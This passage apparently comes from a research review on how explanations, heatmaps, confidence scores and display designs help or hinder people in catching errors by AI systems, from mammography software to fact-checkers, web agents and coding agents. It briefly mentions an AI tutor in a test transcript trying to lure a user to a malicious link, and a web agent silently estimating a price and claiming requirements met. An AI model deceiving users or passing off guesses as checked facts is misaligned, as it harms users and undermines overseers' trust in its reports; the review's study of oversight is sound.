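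Heatmaps did more to help people tell right suggestions from wrong ones, but only when the quality of the heatmap matched the quality of the suggestion. When an accurate heatmap came with a wrong suggestion, or a poor heatmap with a right one, people were 4.9 points less accurate than with no explanation. When the explanation did match, people did best with text and heatmaps together, by 7.1 points over text alone and 4.5 points over heatmaps alone. This benefit remained after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, but some of the study's smaller effects disappeared.

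An overseer can't choose to see only the explanations whose quality matches the correctness of the advice. The radiologists rated explanations of wrong suggestions much lower on average, so a poor explanation is some evidence of an error. But the researchers selected X-rays to cover a wide range of explanation quality, so misleading explanations may be more or less common in ordinary use.

Participants were poor judges of which explanations helped them. They liked text best and ranked heatmaps below no explanation. They had been told that each condition used a different AI, and on average they thought the one with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although all four were equally accurate. People caught the fewest errors with text alone, yet a hospital that asked its doctors which explanation they wanted might well choose it.

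### Does the form of the explanation matter?

The form of a written explanation may matter as much as its presence. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that assist with radiological diagnosis. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, physicians were most accurate, and relied on the model more appropriately, when it set out its reasoning step by step. A differential diagnosis, which lists the diseases that could explain the findings, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. This is another case in which a form of explanation familiar to doctors was not the safest.

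This may be because step-by-step reasoning gives a physician separate claims to check against the image. If one step mentions fluid that she can't see, she has a specific reason to doubt the conclusion. A list of plausible diseases, by contrast, can rank the wrong one first without containing any false statement for her to catch.

*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) found a similar pattern in interviews with radiologists about AI explanations of TNM staging, which describes how far a cancer has spread. One kind of explanation let radiologists verify individual lesions and so detect local errors, but not check how the AI had got from the lesions to a stage. Another kind won the most trust because it resembled clinical reasoning. These findings are radiologists' impressions of the explanations, not measurements of how many errors they caught.

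In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a heatmap alone did not improve radiologists' accuracy, but a heatmap and a measure of the AI's certainty together improved it by 2.8%. The radiologists found the heatmaps unintuitive at first because most of the colour lay around the edge of the tumour, while they were used to looking at the lesion itself. The AI's certainty had the most influence on whether they changed a diagnosis. Showing the AI's certainty can help radiologists catch errors only if the AI is less certain when it is wrong.

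Evidence from dermatology also suggests that clinicians do not mainly use explanations to test the AI's reasoning. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* compared the features clinicians used to diagnose a skin lesion with the features the AI gave as its reasons. When the two diagnoses agreed, clinicians trusted the AI only slightly more if the reasons overlapped. The correlation was 0.087 over 871 images, where 0 would mean no relationship. It should have been much stronger if clinicians were checking the AI's reasons against their own. However, the analysis left out the images on which clinicians disagreed with the AI, where noticing a bad reason would help them most.

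People without medical training may use explanations differently. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, some readers of radiology reports who were wrong on their own switched to the right answer after seeing an explanation of a wrong AI prediction. The researchers think the explanations prompted people to reflect on their own decisions. Experts have more settled opinions and less time for each case, so the effect may not apply to them.

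### Why do the results disagree?

The five main trials differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| Trial | People and design | Wrong advice | Explanation | Response to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesapane and colleagues | 6 breast radiologists, heatmaps always last | Category changed by one | Grad-CAM heatmap | Followed 36% without heatmaps, 18% with them |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians, random groups | Estimates from deliberately biased models | Heatmap | Lost 11.3 points of accuracy without heatmaps, 9.1 with them (could be chance) |
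| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | 92 radiologists, random groups | Category changed by one or two | Heatmap drawn by hand, with or without a chart | 28% correct overall, no significant difference in total errors between groups |
| Prinster and colleagues | 220 physicians, random groups | Wrong diagnosis from a simulated AI | Boxes or a comparison image | 23.6% correct with boxes, 26.1% with the image (could be chance) |
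| Kayser and colleagues | 85 doctors and students, random order | The model's own errors | Text, heatmap or both | Accuracy with text 6.2 points lower than with heatmaps, 7.3 lower than with both |

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because some of the trials that found no benefit could have missed one. If heatmaps had halved the harm from Jabbour's biased models, as they seemed to halve the errors in Pesapane's study, clinicians would have recovered about 5.7 points, which is within the confidence interval. The comparison in Rezazade Mehrizi's study was too small to exclude an effect of that size, and Prinster's study had no group without an explanation. These three trials give good reason to doubt that explanations solve the problem, but they don't show that heatmaps are useless.

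The order of the sessions could account for much of Pesapane's result. None of the other four trials always put the same explanation last, and none found a benefit nearly as large. Bernstein's study of chest X-rays gives a rough idea of how much being last might matter. On cancers that the AI called normal, the miss rate was up to 12 percentage points lower in the last session than in the other sessions with AI, although the boxes added in that session never appeared on those images. That is two-thirds of the 18-point fall in Pesapane's study, but the estimate comes from very few readings.

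In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with the prediction and a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% and then to 88.5%. The heatmaps came last here too, but the final step added only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. So a third session does not always bring a large improvement. But these figures combine right and wrong predictions, so an improvement on a small number of wrong ones would barely change them.

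Expertise is a less convincing explanation. Pesapane's participants were breast radiologists reading mammograms, and specialists should be better at judging whether the coloured tissue supports a rating. More than half of Rezazade Mehrizi's radiologists read fewer than ten mammograms a week, and Jabbour's clinicians were not reading in a radiology department. But in Pesapane's study, the least experienced radiologists gained most from the heatmaps. Most of Prinster's participants were also radiologists, and they still accepted the majority of wrong suggestions.

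The kind of error may matter more. Kayser's participants used a poor heatmap as a warning. When they correctly rejected a suggestion, they rated less accurate heatmaps as more useful. If Pesapane's radiologists saw heatmaps from the unaltered model, some of them had a similar warning, because the heatmap did not match the rating beside it. Jabbour's clinicians also had a warning, but to use it they had to infer from highlighted bones that the model was relying on age. With an ordinary mistake, the heatmap may give no warning and instead highlight real tissue that could plausibly support the wrong answer. In that situation, Kayser's participants did worse than with no explanation.

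## Does the same pattern appear when people check language models and AI agents?

When a language model answers a question, the overlay is usually more text, such as a citation or quotation, a confidence score, or a written account of the reasoning. It may also be a highlight over the phrases the answer relies on. AI agents, which carry out tasks by browsing websites or writing and running code, also log their steps.

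Written explanations made doctors more likely to accept wrong suggestions about chest X-rays. But a claim in text is often easier to check than a shadow on an X-ray, because a person can open the cited page or run the code. Overlays might therefore work better for language models and agents than they do in radiology.

### Ten versions of a fact-check

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers to real users, and trained raters had already established which were accurate. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains whether each claim is accurate and gives a verdict. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and took the most common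 verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

The fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while people working without it averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of several people was right about 71% of the time. A company would want people to review these sentences, so the researchers tested how best to help them do it.

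The researchers recruited ten separate groups, averaging 72 people, through the research platform Prolific. One group had no help from the AI, and the other nine saw different parts of its output. Everyone could search the web, and the displays carried a warning that the AI's information might be misleading. The table shows the share of correct decisions in three of the groups.

| What people saw | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong | All 280 sentences |
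|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasons and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% figure is an estimate from the other two figures in its row. People who saw the reasons and verdicts did best when the fact-checker was right, but they caught far fewer of its errors than people working alone. Adding the confidence score did not prevent this. Showing people only a verdict and a confidence score also made them significantly worse at catching the fact-checker's errors.

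Search results and quotations were the only display that helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. They did not clearly improve the catch rate, since the difference between 61.5% and 64.0% could easily be due to chance. People in this group also saw no verdict, so they had no wrong one to overrule. Jain and colleagues point out that the evidence may have been sound even where the verdict was wrong. If the AI found the right page but misread it, hiding its verdict removes the mistake and keeps the useful evidence.

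Two other displays neither helped nor harmed. One gave only search results, without selected quotations, and the other showed arguments for and against the sentence's accuracy side by side. People may have ignored both displays.

The advantage of showing only evidence is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers compared nine displays with the same unaided group, and only this one did significantly better (p = 0.023). When they offered a bonus for accuracy, people with the evidence scored 72.4% and people without it 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The bonus raised unaided people's accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the fact-checker got wrong, but people who saw the reasons and verdicts still relied on them too much.

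Practice also changed the results. In a later round, when many raters had more experience, unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1%. Showing raters the evidence no longer helped, and the full display with a confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0%. The reanalysis of the British CAD trial suggested a similar pattern among skilled readers.

Jain and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a company accepted the fact-checker's confident verdicts and sent the other 280 sentences to people. Accuracy across all 1,918 sentences would rise from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3% if those people had no help and 91.3% if they had the evidence. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences, so the gains may be slightly too high. Nobody would review roughly 125 of the fact-checker's 236 or so errors, because they were in sentences it was confident about.

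Research on checking answers about documents supports showing people evidence rather than explanations. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers using the whole document, passages retrieved by a tool, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People using the retrieved passages were faster than those using the whole document and did about as well. People using the explanations also decided quickly, but they relied on them too much and were less accurate.

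*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure of how well a written justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, and concludes that making justifications more useful for this requires outside information. That makes sense, because a model that has made a mistake can also write a convincing defence of it.

### Two suggested answers, or several smaller questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, to test a wider range of problems, including science questions, long reading passages, factual searches and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The comparison covered 122 questions on which the model's confidence was low.

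Some participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Others used subtask delegation, in which the model split a question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and asked the participant for help with the rest. It then combined the results into a final answer.

| Kind of help | Accuracy when AI right (46 questions) | Accuracy when AI wrong (76 questions) |
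|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtask delegation | 35.8% | 20.5% |

The suggested answers clearly helped when the model was right. The gain of 5.3 points when it was wrong could be chance. Participants adopted an AI suggestion 61% of the time on these questions, which Xu and colleagues call overreliance. But participants caught at least as many errors as they did unaided, so there is no sign that the suggestions made them worse. The difference between the two gains is also uncertain, at about 12 points with a standard error of roughly 7.

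Participants tended to fixate on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct, so offering an alternative did not give them a neutral choice.

Delegation did not show the same asymmetry, but it did not significantly improve accuracy in either column. Xu and colleagues suggest that it carries less risk of overreliance because participants did not view the model's answers. But they also describe the interface as displaying the AI's proposed answers beside the subtasks. People also had little to do on some tasks. For the reading passages, where accuracy rose by 25 points, the model delegated only 0.5% of the subtasks to them, so nearly all of that gain came from the model's own work.

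Delegation scored 0% on the deception transcripts. In one of them, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model split this case into ten questions about topics such as weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The subtasks drew people's attention away from the problem, as a detection mark can draw a radiologist's attention away from an unmarked cancer.

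A confidence score would not have helped them. On the deception transcripts, the AUC of the model's confidence was about 0.5, so its confidence was about as high on wrong answers as on right ones. Even an informative score may not be enough. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes research in which confidence scores made people's trust better match the AI's accuracy but did not improve their decisions. People still could not tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

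### Highlights and written reasons

Highlighted Chain of Thought is a way of prompting a language model to connect its reasoning to the question. *HoT* (2025) prompts the model to repeat the question with tags around the important phrases, then refer back to them in its explanation. If the tags appear as coloured highlights, a reader can match each step to the fact it uses.

Highlights could expose an answer that ignores or changes a fact in the question. They are less likely to expose faulty reasoning, because a model can highlight two correct numbers and then add them when it should have subtracted. The highlights also come from the same model as the answer, so they are not an independent check.

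*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared highlights with written explanations. Its 95 participants, about half of them trained tutors, judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by praising effort rather than ability. They saw GPT-4's verdicts, which were right in 16 of every 20 cases, along with either highlights on the parts of the praise that GPT-4 classified as effective or a written explanation of the verdict. The table combines the tutors and the other participants.

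| What people saw | Overall accuracy | Correct when GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70.5% | 47% |
| Verdict | 72.3% | 29% |
| Verdict and highlights | 73.5% | 28% |
| Verdict and reasons | 73.7% | 23% |
| Verdict, highlights and reasons | 74.9% | 22% |

Overall accuracy rose by about 4 points from the top row to the bottom, but the share of GPT-4's errors that people caught fell by more than half. Most of that drop occurred when people saw GPT-4's verdict without an explanation. Adding written reasons lowered the catch rate further, while adding highlights had no significant effect on it. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed overall accuracy, although people took 10 to 13 seconds per case with explanations and 6 or 7 with only a verdict. People would have been 80% accurate if they had copied GPT-4 every time.

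The trained tutors accepted fewer of GPT-4's errors than the other participants did, but they also rejected more of its correct verdicts, which made them less accurate overall.

### Do people read the explanations?

An explanation can help people catch an AI's error only if they read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted which university students would drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Most groups also saw an explanation with the suggestion. The AI was a prediction system simpler than a language model.

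Spillner and colleagues tested whether participants were paying attention by hiding an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation. Of the participants who were shown it, 87% failed the test. The researchers concede that they hid the instruction too well. They also put it in the easiest task, where the AI agreed with every participant's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. Across the whole experiment, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's output in 44.8% of cases.

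People spent about half as long on the AI's output when it agreed with them as when it disagreed. This is a sensible way to save time, but it means people give the least attention to mistakes they share with the AI. The same applies to a radiologist who overlooks a cancer that the software also fails to mark.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. But people with no experience of AI who saw text explanations switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%).

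People do read the supporting material in some settings. In a fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants did not over-rely more with explanations than without them, and their comments suggest they often used the evidence to identify persuasive but misleading explanations. Checking the evidence was the central task in this study, whereas Spillner's participants could often decide from the student's record alone.

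Busy professionals may be more like Spillner's participants. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied physicians answering dermatology cases with an AI that cites sources. It argues that citations can replace the checking they are meant to encourage. Every physician who used the AI saw citations, so the study can't show how much of the reliance was due to them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites a more encouraging result from Kim and colleagues, who found that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

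### Checking an agent's steps

An agent's answer may depend on dozens of steps, any of which could have gone wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows its actions in a log with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

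In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the log. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so these differences are uncertain.

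Participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan, open the right website and still read the wrong price, so a reasonable plan, like a plausible heatmap, is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

For the last study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full log and added highlights to the text and screenshots. Participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts of errors caught are calculated from the published averages.

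| Measure | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display did not help participants catch more errors. Accuracy rose slightly because they accepted all 24 correct answers instead of 22. They seemed to find errors faster, but with so few people this could be chance. They were also more confident when they missed errors. That increase is only just distinguishable from chance, but it is the most worrying result because a confident overseer has less reason to look again.

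The checklist may have caused some of this confidence. It put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent reported meeting, even if the agent was mistaken. Participants therefore saw the agent's mistaken claims presented as if they had been checked.

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can run an agent's code, so they should be well placed to catch its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people six short Python tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two, it had a defect that made the automatic tests fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, which the tests did not detect.

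Participants readily identified the defects that caused a visible failure, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent ones (39%). Although the researchers had told them that the tests covered only basic functions, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix a silent defect.

Most participants did more than accept the test result, as the researchers found by tracing how far they got with each silent defect.

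| How far participants got | Tasks with a silent defect (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made any check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following this path. The largest drop-off was between making a check and making one relevant to the defect. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

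Search failures made up about 30% of radiologists' misses in Kundel and Nodine's study. The comparable failure here was never producing evidence that could have exposed the defect, and it accounted for about four-fifths of the unfixed defects. The comparison is rough because some participants may have read the faulty line without leaving any trace in the records. Still, it suggests that people checking code need help deciding what to test more than they need encouragement to test.

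Python beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference to the fix rate. Participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after the researchers showed them how their earlier solutions had performed. They checked no more often in the last three tasks, but they recognised more of the defects. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

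The passing tests gave participants a reason to think nothing was wrong, much like a "no findings" label on a mammogram. But every participant saw the passing tests on these tasks, so Dissanayake and colleagues could not measure how many more silent defects people would have caught without them.

### How far does the comparison with radiology go?

An AI's verdict influences both radiologists and people who check language models. Chen's participants caught fewer errors when they saw GPT-4's answer, and radiologists caught fewer when an AI gave them a wrong category.

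Omissions by language models and AI agents are also hard to see. In one task, Magentic-UI had to collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe website. Five of ten completed attempts gave a wrong result, usually because the agent had not scrolled to a section of examples. Its log listed the pages it had opened but not what it had skipped. A participant in a later study said of the agent's search, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong".

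The main difference is that people can often check text or code immediately. A radiologist who doubts a mark may have to wait for further tests, while a fact-checker can read the source and a programmer can try another input. This may be why quotations without a verdict did not lower the catch rate in Jain's experiment, though marks on mammograms often have lowered it. But a source can confirm only the claims it covers. Someone who checks each claim in a summary against its source can still miss an important exception that the summary left out, and reading the source takes time that the AI was supposed to save.

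AI errors were more common in all of these experiments than cancers are in screening. The AI was wrong in a fifth of Chen's cases, half of the cases in the last Magentic-UI study and 62% of Xu's. As models become more accurate, errors will become rarer and people may check less carefully.

In the coding study, a single success may have undone the effect of a visible failure. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the tasks differed in difficulty. If the effect is real, an agent that succeeds hundreds of times in a row will be much harder to oversee than the ones in these experiments.

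## Which displays and working routines help people catch more errors?

A hospital can change when radiologists see its software's output, what form the output takes and what they have to do before accepting it. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly on students and online volunteers. Many of the tests counted every cancer that participants missed, including cancers the software had found, so a lower total doesn't always mean that participants caught more of the software's errors.

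### Reading without the AI first

The oldest safeguard is to have the radiologist finish her own reading before she sees the software's marks. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (2002) for Second Look, an early CAD product, describes marks that direct her attention to suspicious areas "after the initial reading has been completed". This order lets her search without distraction and form her own judgement to compare with the software's.

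Kunar had volunteers judge mammograms either once before seeing the software's boxes and again afterwards, or with the boxes visible from the start. The 20 volunteers had no medical training, and each judged 1,000 mammograms in each condition. A tenth of the mammograms contained a cancer. The simulated software put a box around 60% of the cancers, put the box in the wrong place for 20% and showed no box for the other 20%. Volunteers missed 21% of the cancers when they first judged without the boxes, compared with 29% when the boxes were there from the start. False alarms did not differ significantly.

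The improvement came mainly from cancers with a misplaced box. Answering first did not clearly help with cancers that had no box, because the difference there could easily be due to chance. Volunteers missed more correctly boxed cancers when they answered first (11% versus 6%), perhaps because some stuck to a wrong first answer.

Some of the improvement may not have come from real catches either. Kunar suggests that volunteers saw a box, assumed the software had found a cancer they had overlooked, and changed their answer to "present". They took only about half a second over the second answer, compared with 1.25 seconds over the first, so they can hardly have searched again. A misplaced box surrounds healthy tissue, but as in the 2017 experiments, volunteers didn't have to say where the cancer was, so those who accepted the false mark were also counted as having found it. Other volunteers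 may have made a real catch by finding the cancer themselves and keeping to their answer, but the totals don't separate the two groups.

The evidence on whether deciding first helps radiologists is not encouraging. In Pesapane's study, wrong AI categories swayed radiologists almost as often when they had decided first as when they had not. In Cole's study, which used old CAD software, radiologists kept almost all of their first ratings, including many that the software's marks should have led them to correct. Deciding first may protect radiologists from the software's errors only when they don't much trust it, and then they also lose much of its benefit.

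Knowing that marks will follow can also make the first search less thorough. In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues, 2019), 52 non-experts searched artificial images for clusters of small specks. Their first search was narrower when they expected marks, but the number of unmarked targets they found did not differ significantly with and without the software.

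Kunar argues that her results count against this worry, but she compared reading before the boxes appear with having boxes from the start, not with unaided reading. The first search could be worse than an unaided one and still be better than a search with boxes on the screen.

Reading in this order also takes longer, which helps explain why newer products no longer require it. PowerLook Tomo Detection works on three-dimensional mammograms and shows its findings during the first reading. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2017), no other mammography software of that kind existed at the time. Its main trial aimed to show that radiologists would read faster with the software and that their AUC would not fall by 0.05 or more. The manufacturer did not have to show that radiologists caught more of the software's errors. Transpara's FDA clearance lets users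 choose the order of reading.

### Showing marks only on request

Researchers have tested two different displays under this name. In a study by Hupse and colleagues (2013), radiologists clicked on a place that worried them, and the software showed its mark and score for that place if it had any. In another of Kunar's experiments, volunteers gave an answer and then chose whether to see the boxes for the whole image. Hupse's display can't point out a cancer the radiologist never noticed, but it can help her judge something she has noticed, which could prevent decision failures.

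In Hupse's study, nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 cases both with ordinary marks and with marks shown on request. Their sensitivity was 84% with ordinary marks and 91% with marks on request, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CAD on-demand improves reader interpretation*. A measure of accuracy at low false-positive rates rose from 0.57 without marks to 0.62 with marks on request, but did not change with ordinary marks.

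This is the best evidence from experts for any change in how marks appear, but it has two weaknesses. The unaided scores seem to come from the first half of the sessions with ordinary marks, when the radiologists knew that marks would follow. If they searched less thoroughly because of this, the comparison overstates the benefit of showing marks on request. The figures also combine cancers that the software found with cancers that it missed, so they don't show whether radiologists caught more of the software's errors.

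Kunar's volunteers missed 32% of cancers when the boxes appeared only on request, compared with 26% when the boxes were always visible, although false alarms fell from 30% to 17%. They asked for the boxes about as often on healthy images as on images with a cancer, so they were not good at judging when they needed help. The two displays did not differ significantly for cancers with a misplaced box or no box. False alarms probably fell because volunteers did not see the false boxes unless they asked for them. When they did ask, false boxes misled them more often than when the boxes were always visible.

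Drew, Guthrie and Reback's letter experiments had raised hopes for hiding CAD marks at first, and AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* cited them as a reason to do so. Kunar notes that participants in those experiments earned points for good performance, which may have encouraged them to request the marks more often.

Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020), in *Suspicious minds*, tested a display much like Hupse's on just over 40 non-experts and found no benefit. Sensitivity was 67.3% without software and 65.7% with marks on request, a difference well within chance. Click records showed that when no mark appeared at a suspicious place, the typical participant reported a target there only about 1% of the time. Participants were usually right, because most such places were healthy, but the software had left 4 of every 40 targets unmarked, and clicking on one of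 those also showed nothing. Showing marks only on request keeps people from taking an unmarked image as entirely clear, but they can still dismiss a target they suspected because no mark appears when they click on it.

### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" do this. With AI, a person might have to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, or wait for the suggestion to appear.

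Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such steps reduced overreliance compared with showing people only an explanation. Unlike most of the mammography experiments, theirs measured how people responded to wrong advice. But the participants were lay people, and the task was not a visual search.

The designs that helped people catch more errors were also less popular. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most, so these designs may be of little help to the overseers who most need them.

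Forcing people to think about the software's suggestions should help less when the software misses something, because there is no suggestion to think about. If it misses a cancer, a pause gives the radiologist more time but no reason to look in the right place. Volunteers who received "speeding tickets" in Wolfe's experiment slowed down but did not become more accurate, and Kunar's volunteers spent little time on the second look they had to take.

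Pauses also slow down screening. A ten-second pause on each of 200 mammograms adds 33 minutes to a session. A clinic could save time by requiring a pause only when the radiologist disagrees with the AI, but then the radiologist would not be prompted to look again at a cancer they had both missed.

### Changing the wording or the size of marks

A box on an image attracts the eye, so a message beside the image might do less harm. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) tested this with 152 students in four groups. Each student judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed a cancer. The simulated software flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images. Flagged images came with the message "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely", depending on the group. For unflagged images, two groups saw no message and the other two saw "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

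Students still relied on the software when its output was only text. They missed more cancers overall when every image had a message, but false alarms did not differ. The group that saw "Cancer Present" on flagged images and no message on the others missed the fewest cancers.

Patterson and Kunar also report that the gap in misses between flagged and unflagged cancers was wider when every image had a message, which suggests that an explicit all-clear may do more harm than no message. That finding is less secure because the group that saw "Cancer Likely" on some images missed more of the flagged cancers than the unflagged ones. Patterson and Kunar can't explain this, and it would have narrowed the average gap for the groups without an all-clear. The result for total misses is more secure, because that group's extra misses worked against it. No group worked without software, so the experiment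 can't show whether any of the messages was better than none.

A clinic could still act on the result with little effort by switching off labels such as "no findings", but it would then need another way to tell whether the software had found nothing or had failed to run.

Another option is to show how strong the software's evidence is for each region. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) studied CAD that drew larger marks for stronger evidence. Eight experienced British readers viewed each examination without marks and then with them. The table shows how often they recalled women whose mammograms were marked for a mass.

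| Woman's condition | Small mark | Large mark |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 17 of 24 (71%) | 49 of 52 (94%) |
| Healthy | 14 of 275 (5%) | 19 of 197 (10%) |

The size of the mark may not have caused the difference. The software gave large marks to masses that looked more suspicious, and readers would probably have recalled more of those women anyway. If size did influence readers, a small mark on a real cancer could reassure them, as low scores may have done in Taib's study.

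Gilbert and colleagues also conclude that missing marks did not mislead the readers, who recalled 29 of the 193 women whose cancer had no correct mark. But nobody read the same examinations entirely without CAD, and nearly all of these cancers were found only after that screening round. Many may not have been visible during the round, so there is no way to tell how many the readers should have caught.

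The evidence that scores can mislead people is firmer. In a second experiment in *Suspicious minds*, a score from 1 to 10 appeared below each image. Du-Crow and colleagues had spread the healthy images evenly across the ten scores, so the score was meaningless on those images. Even so, people looked longer at images with high scores and reported more false findings in them, over a third more when the score was above 7. They spent less time on images with low scores, where anything the AI missed would be.

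### Telling people how accurate the system is

Kunar and colleagues (2024) tested whether people catch more errors when they know how often the software is wrong. They recruited 645 people online, and each judged 200 mammograms, 12 of which showed a cancer. Six groups saw boxes from the software that correctly marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, depending on the group. Three of these groups knew the figure. A seventh group saw no boxes.

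Knowing the figure had no effect on misses. It increased false alarms with the 33% and 67% systems but not with the 83% system. The study doesn't report misses separately for cancers the boxes failed to mark, so disclosure could have changed how often people caught those cancers without changing the total number of misses. Each person saw only two unmarked cancers with the 83% system.

Kunar and colleagues suggest that telling people the software's accuracy led them to trust it too much. They also mention the opposite explanation, that people who learned the software was poor stopped using it, and this seems to fit the results better. People who did not know the accuracy of the 33% system raised fewer false alarms than people with no boxes at all, perhaps because they assumed an image without a box was clear. People who knew its accuracy did not differ significantly from the group without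 boxes on any measure. They may sensibly have stopped making that assumption.

The wording of the disclosure was also easy to misunderstand. One group read that the box "will highlight the cancer 83% of the time". That is the system's sensitivity, but someone might take it to mean that a box is right 83% of the time. In fact, 58 of the 200 images had a box, and only 10 of those boxes (about one in six) marked a cancer. Of the 142 images without a box, one had a cancer. A person looking at a particular image needs those two figures.

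Radiologists who know a system's accuracy can still follow its errors. Bernstein and colleagues told the radiologists in their study that each AI program had an AUC above 0.85, and wrong labels still misled them. The radiologists in Matsumoto's study also knew how accurate the AI's boxes were, and one still relied on them almost completely. Neither study had a comparison group that didn't know the accuracy, so disclosing it may have helped a little.

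More specific warnings might work better because they give radiologists something particular to search for. PowerLook does not detect calcifications. It found 44 of 48 cancers (92%) in cases with a soft-tissue abnormality, but 44 of 61 (72%) when cases with only calcifications are included. The FDA summary therefore warns radiologists to review the whole set of images for calcifications and other missed lesions. Patterson and Kunar also cite an experiment by Kunar and Watson (2023) in which describing CAD as fallible reduced overreliance, so a plain warning may work better than a percentage.

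### Deleting the AI's result or outlining its finding

A radiologist who wrongly overrules the AI may have to defend that decision if the AI's advice is on record. Bernstein and colleagues found that radiologists ordered slightly fewer unnecessary scans when they expected the AI's result to be deleted from the patient's file. The order of the sessions with and without deletion varied between radiologists, which makes this comparison more reliable than the study's other one.

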